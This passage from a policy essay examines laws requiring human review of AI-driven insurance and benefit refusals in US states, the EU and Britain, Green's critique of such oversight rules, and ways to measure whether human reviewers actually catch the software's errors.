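| Colorado HB 1139 (from January 2027) | Qualified professional | Software must use the patient's own clinical history | Periodic audits of the software's accuracy |
| Utah SB 319 (from January 2027) | A reviewer using independent medical judgement | May not rely solely on any other source | Published approval and refusal statistics |
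| WISeR (Medicare, six states) | Licensed clinician | Medicare's coverage rules and the patient's records | Federal monitoring, with payments adjusted for quality |

Many of these laws forbid insurers to use AI as the "sole" basis for a refusal. The laws of Georgia and Alabama also use this wording, according to *7 AI health insurance state laws passed in 2026* (Becker's, 2026). Under a narrow reading, a doctor's click would be enough to comply. Texas closes this gap by banning software from making a refusal "wholly or partly", as the AMA reports, but it still lets insurers use software for administrative support. An insurer might argue that sorting claims into a pile for refusal is administrative, even if a doctor then signs the whole pile.

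Utah goes further by requiring the reviewer to exercise independent medical judgement, as PYMNTS's *States Expand Guardrails on AI Use in Health Insurance Decisions* explains. Arizona similarly requires a medical director to individually review a case before a denial, according to the Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026). Such a review is a real check, but a regulator would struggle to prove that it had not taken place.

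The tests mostly concern credentials, paperwork and the software. The Iowa attestation described by the National Law Review would show that the reviewer was qualified, but Cigna's medical directors were also qualified doctors. California goes somewhat further by requiring insurers to give the treating doctor the name and direct telephone number of the professional responsible for a refusal. A doctor who might have to explain a decision has more reason to read the file. But the law sets no minimum review time and does not require insurers to test whether reviewers notice wrong refusals.

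State laws also leave out many patients. Most workers with employer insurance are in plans that the employer funds itself, which federal law generally exempts from state insurance rules, according to KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026). Federal law entitles these workers to a "full and fair" review, but no official guidance explains what that means when an insurer uses AI. The Trump administration has also proposed a federal law that would override many state AI laws, which could remove some existing protections.

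Traditional Medicare, the federal insurance program mainly for people over 65, seldom requires approval before treatment. In WISeR, a pilot that began in January 2026, technology companies use AI to decide whether Medicare should pay for certain services that the government considers prone to waste, such as some knee operations and skin substitutes. A clinician has to review a request before a company refuses it. But the companies earn a share of the money they save Medicare, so the clinician's employer gains from each refusal. Adjusting the companies' pay for quality is meant to offset this. Doctors can also resubmit a refused request, but each attempt takes time, and the patient may be in pain while waiting.

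### The approvals nobody checks

These rules protect claimants because a wrong refusal can leave someone untreated or in debt, whereas a wrong approval usually costs the insurer money. But they don't require any check on approvals.

In an invented example, an insurer receives 10,000 requests, of which 9,000 meet its rules and 1,000 do not. The software misjudges 5% of each group, so it proposes to refuse 450 valid requests and approves 50 invalid ones. A doctor reviews the 1,400 proposed refusals, of which 450 are mistakes and 950 are justified. If she catches 60% of the mistakes, she corrects 270 and leaves 180 valid requests refused. If she also overturns 5% of the justified refusals, she adds about 48 wrong approvals to the software's 50.

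The review has cut wrong refusals by more than half but nearly doubled wrong approvals. The insurer would not know either figure, but it can look for wrong approvals itself and has a financial reason to do so, which makes the asymmetry easier to defend in insurance. The argument is weaker when a wrong approval harms the patient, for example by paying for an operation she does not need. It is also weaker for public benefits, because an agency that discovers an overpayment years later may demand the money back from someone who has already spent it.

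The harmful answer may be called a discharge rather than a refusal. DERM does most harm when it wrongly clears a cancer, so an equivalent rule would require a dermatologist to review its discharges but not its referrals.

### "Solely" automated decisions in Europe

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which applies well beyond insurance, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation can still automate such a decision if it is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. When the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A European customer may therefore have to ask for a human decision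 after a refusal, whereas a Californian patient is entitled to one beforehand.

Article 22 covers "solely" automated decisions, and an organisation cannot avoid it by adding a token human signature, according to guidelines the EU's data protection authorities completed in 2018. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. PxDx, as the patients describe it, would fail this test because the medical directors did not see the records. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied the same idea to Uber, which had deactivated drivers' accounts after software flagged them for suspected fraud. The court considered the human involvement little more than symbolic.

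In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union considered a different way around the rule. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores that predict whether people will repay their debts. After a lender refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA gave her only general information and argued that only the lender made a decision.

The court ruled that calculating the score was an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to a refusal in almost every case. If the court had accepted SCHUFA's view, the woman would have had no effective protection, because the lender could not explain the score and SCHUFA, which knew how it worked, said it had not made the decision.

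This makes the human's actual influence matter more than her place in the process. But the court did not say what counts as "strongly". A lender that rejects 98% of applicants with poor scores may still have examined each application and agreed with the score.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 of the GDPR. The new version would present automated decisions as permitted under the existing conditions, instead of starting from a right not to be subject to them. It would also clarify that a company can treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. The proposal has no legal force until Parliament and the member states adopt it. A separate law that delayed parts of the AI Act in July 2026 did not change Article 22.

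Britain has already replaced its own version with the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if it has "no meaningful human involvement", and anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision relies on profiling. The Act allows more automated decisions than before, provided that people can learn about the decision, make representations, obtain human intervention and contest it. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data such as health records, so a British health insurer would gain less freedom than a lender.

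The word "meaningful" improves on "solely", but the Act does not define it further and lets ministers do so. Britain's data protection regulator says in its guidance that reviewers should weigh the system's recommendation, consider all the available information and have real influence over the result. Like the EU guidelines, this guidance describes what a good reviewer does but does not specify what share of wrong decisions a reviewer must catch.

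### Green's case against oversight rules

Ben Green of the University of Michigan argues that this omission is fundamental. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. Some forbid solely automated decisions, some require that officials keep their discretion, and some require "meaningful" human involvement. He found that all of them rely on people to spot and correct an algorithm's mistakes, although the research suggests that people mostly can't.

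Green's more serious objection is that an ineffective check makes flawed systems look acceptable. An agency can promise that an official will make the final decision, and so justify adopting an algorithm that would be too unreliable or unfair to use alone. When the algorithm makes a mistake, the agency and the developer can blame that official, who may have had little chance of preventing it.

He proposes that before adopting an algorithm, an agency should have to show that using one is appropriate at all and provide evidence that its planned oversight works. The public could then review that evidence, and the agency would need democratic approval to proceed.

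The European Commission's Joint Research Centre has produced some of the best evidence on the first part of his argument. In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to choose between applicants for jobs or loans. Some received recommendations from an AI that discriminated and others from an AI designed to be fair.

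The professionals were as likely to follow the discriminatory AI as the fair one, so their oversight did not prevent discrimination. Those given the fair AI made less gender-biased choices, but their own biases still affected the results. In later interviews, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness, and the researchers concluded that overseers need guidance on when to override a recommendation.

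This supports Green's view that an agency should fix the algorithm instead of relying on a reviewer. It also counts against leaving the decision to people alone, since the participants had their own biases. But discrimination is especially hard to catch case by case. If the AI prefers one man to one woman, the choice may be reasonable, and the pattern appears only when someone compares hundreds of choices. A doctor who reads van Terheyden's file has a much better chance of noticing that his symptoms justified the test. The experiment therefore shows that individual review is the wrong remedy for bias, but not that it fails against every kind of error.

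Cigna's case partly supports Green and partly contradicts him. As he predicts, the company defended its system by pointing to its doctors. But the patients, who lost their claim for the benefits themselves, could continue their case only because their plans and Californian law promised that a professional would decide. An oversight rule can legitimise a system, but it can also give people a way to challenge one if a court is willing to examine whether a signature reflects actual review.

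The main objection to Green's proposal is delay. An agency that has to prove its oversight works may keep an older process for years, even though nobody required it to prove that process was accurate or fair. The burden would be easier to justify if the agency had to show only that people and the algorithm together do better than the older process.

### Measuring whether anyone looked

To provide that evidence, an agency or insurer has to measure what its reviewers contribute. It could record the time they spend on each case, the share of outputs they reverse, the share of planted errors they catch, or the share of refusals overturned on appeal, but any of these measures can make poor reviewing look good.

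Review times are most useful for detecting reviews that did not happen, because nobody can read a medical record in 1.2 seconds. A long review may still be a bad one. In the circuit-board experiment, people who inspected boards after the robot looked for as long as people working alone but missed more defects. Reviewers could also easily meet a minimum time by leaving the file open.

Managers can do more damage by setting a maximum. *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024) describes Debby Day, a medical director who caught mistakes in files that nurses had prepared. In one case, a nurse had listed a mother as the patient instead of her newborn baby, who needed an epilepsy evaluation. Day corrected the file, which almost certainly prevented a refusal. She says that Cigna told her to work faster and warned that it might fire her. The corrections that made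 her review valuable counted against her when her work was measured by speed.

Reversal rates are easy to collect but hard to interpret. Job centres in Poland once used software to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined the help they could receive. Clerks could change the result, but did so in fewer than one case in 100. They may have been approving the results without checking them, or the software may have been nearly always right.

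A higher reversal rate is not necessarily better. Suppose that 200 of an insurer's 10,000 proposed refusals are wrong. A perfect reviewer would reverse those 200, a rate of 2%. A reviewer who reversed 200 at random would have the same rate, but would on average correct only four mistakes and approve 196 requests that deserved refusal. An insurer that set a target of 2% could not tell the two reviewers apart.

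Planted errors come closest to measuring c1, the share of wrong outputs that a reviewer catches. An insurer could take refusals that independent reviewers have overturned and give them back to its doctors with the original records but without the outcome. It would need to mix in sound refusals, because otherwise a doctor who overturned everything would get a perfect score.

The choice of which errors to plant can still decide the result. If Cigna planted only cases in which the software had misread its list, a doctor who saw nothing but codes could catch them all, yet she would miss every case in which the codes were right but the patient's history justified the medical test. Small trials are also imprecise, since a doctor who catches all 20 planted errors might have a true detection rate as low as 86%. And if planted errors are more common than real ones, she may be more alert during the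 trial than in her ordinary work.

Appeals bring in a new reviewer, sometimes from outside the company. A Cigna doctor first rejected Van Terheyden's appeal because his records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency, which would have been hard to document without a test. Seven months after the blood test, an independent reviewer found it justified, and Cigna paid.

Few patients appeal. Cigna estimated that 5% would appeal a PxDx refusal. PBS News Hour reports that patients with private plans appealed only about 0.2% of more than 49 million refusals in 2021. Even if every appeal had succeeded, insurers would have reversed only one refusal in 500, and could have cited that low rate as proof that their refusals were accurate.

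Critics can make the opposite mistake and overstate the error rate. In a lawsuit over nH Predict, software that UnitedHealth used in decisions about care after a hospital stay, the plaintiffs allege an error rate of 90%. Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New*, notes that this figure was circulating again in September. It is the share of appealed refusals that were reversed. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the error rate across all refusals could be much lower.

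Appeals by another group of Cigna's customers, those in its private Medicare plans, leave the share of wrong refusals very uncertain. Patients appealed about one in five refusals of advance approval, and about 80% of those appeals succeeded, according to figures that a congressional committee chair cited and ProPublica reported. About 16% of all refusals were therefore reversed. The share that were wrong would be 16% if every unappealed refusal was right and 96% if none was. Even the 16% may overstate the first reviewers' mistakes, because a treating doctor can add new evidence on appeal.

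A random sample would narrow that range. If an outside doctor judged 300 randomly chosen cases that the insurer had refused, without knowing its decisions, and found 16% of the refusals wrong, the margin of error would be about four percentage points. Judging 300 approved cases the same way would reveal mistakes that patients have no reason to appeal.
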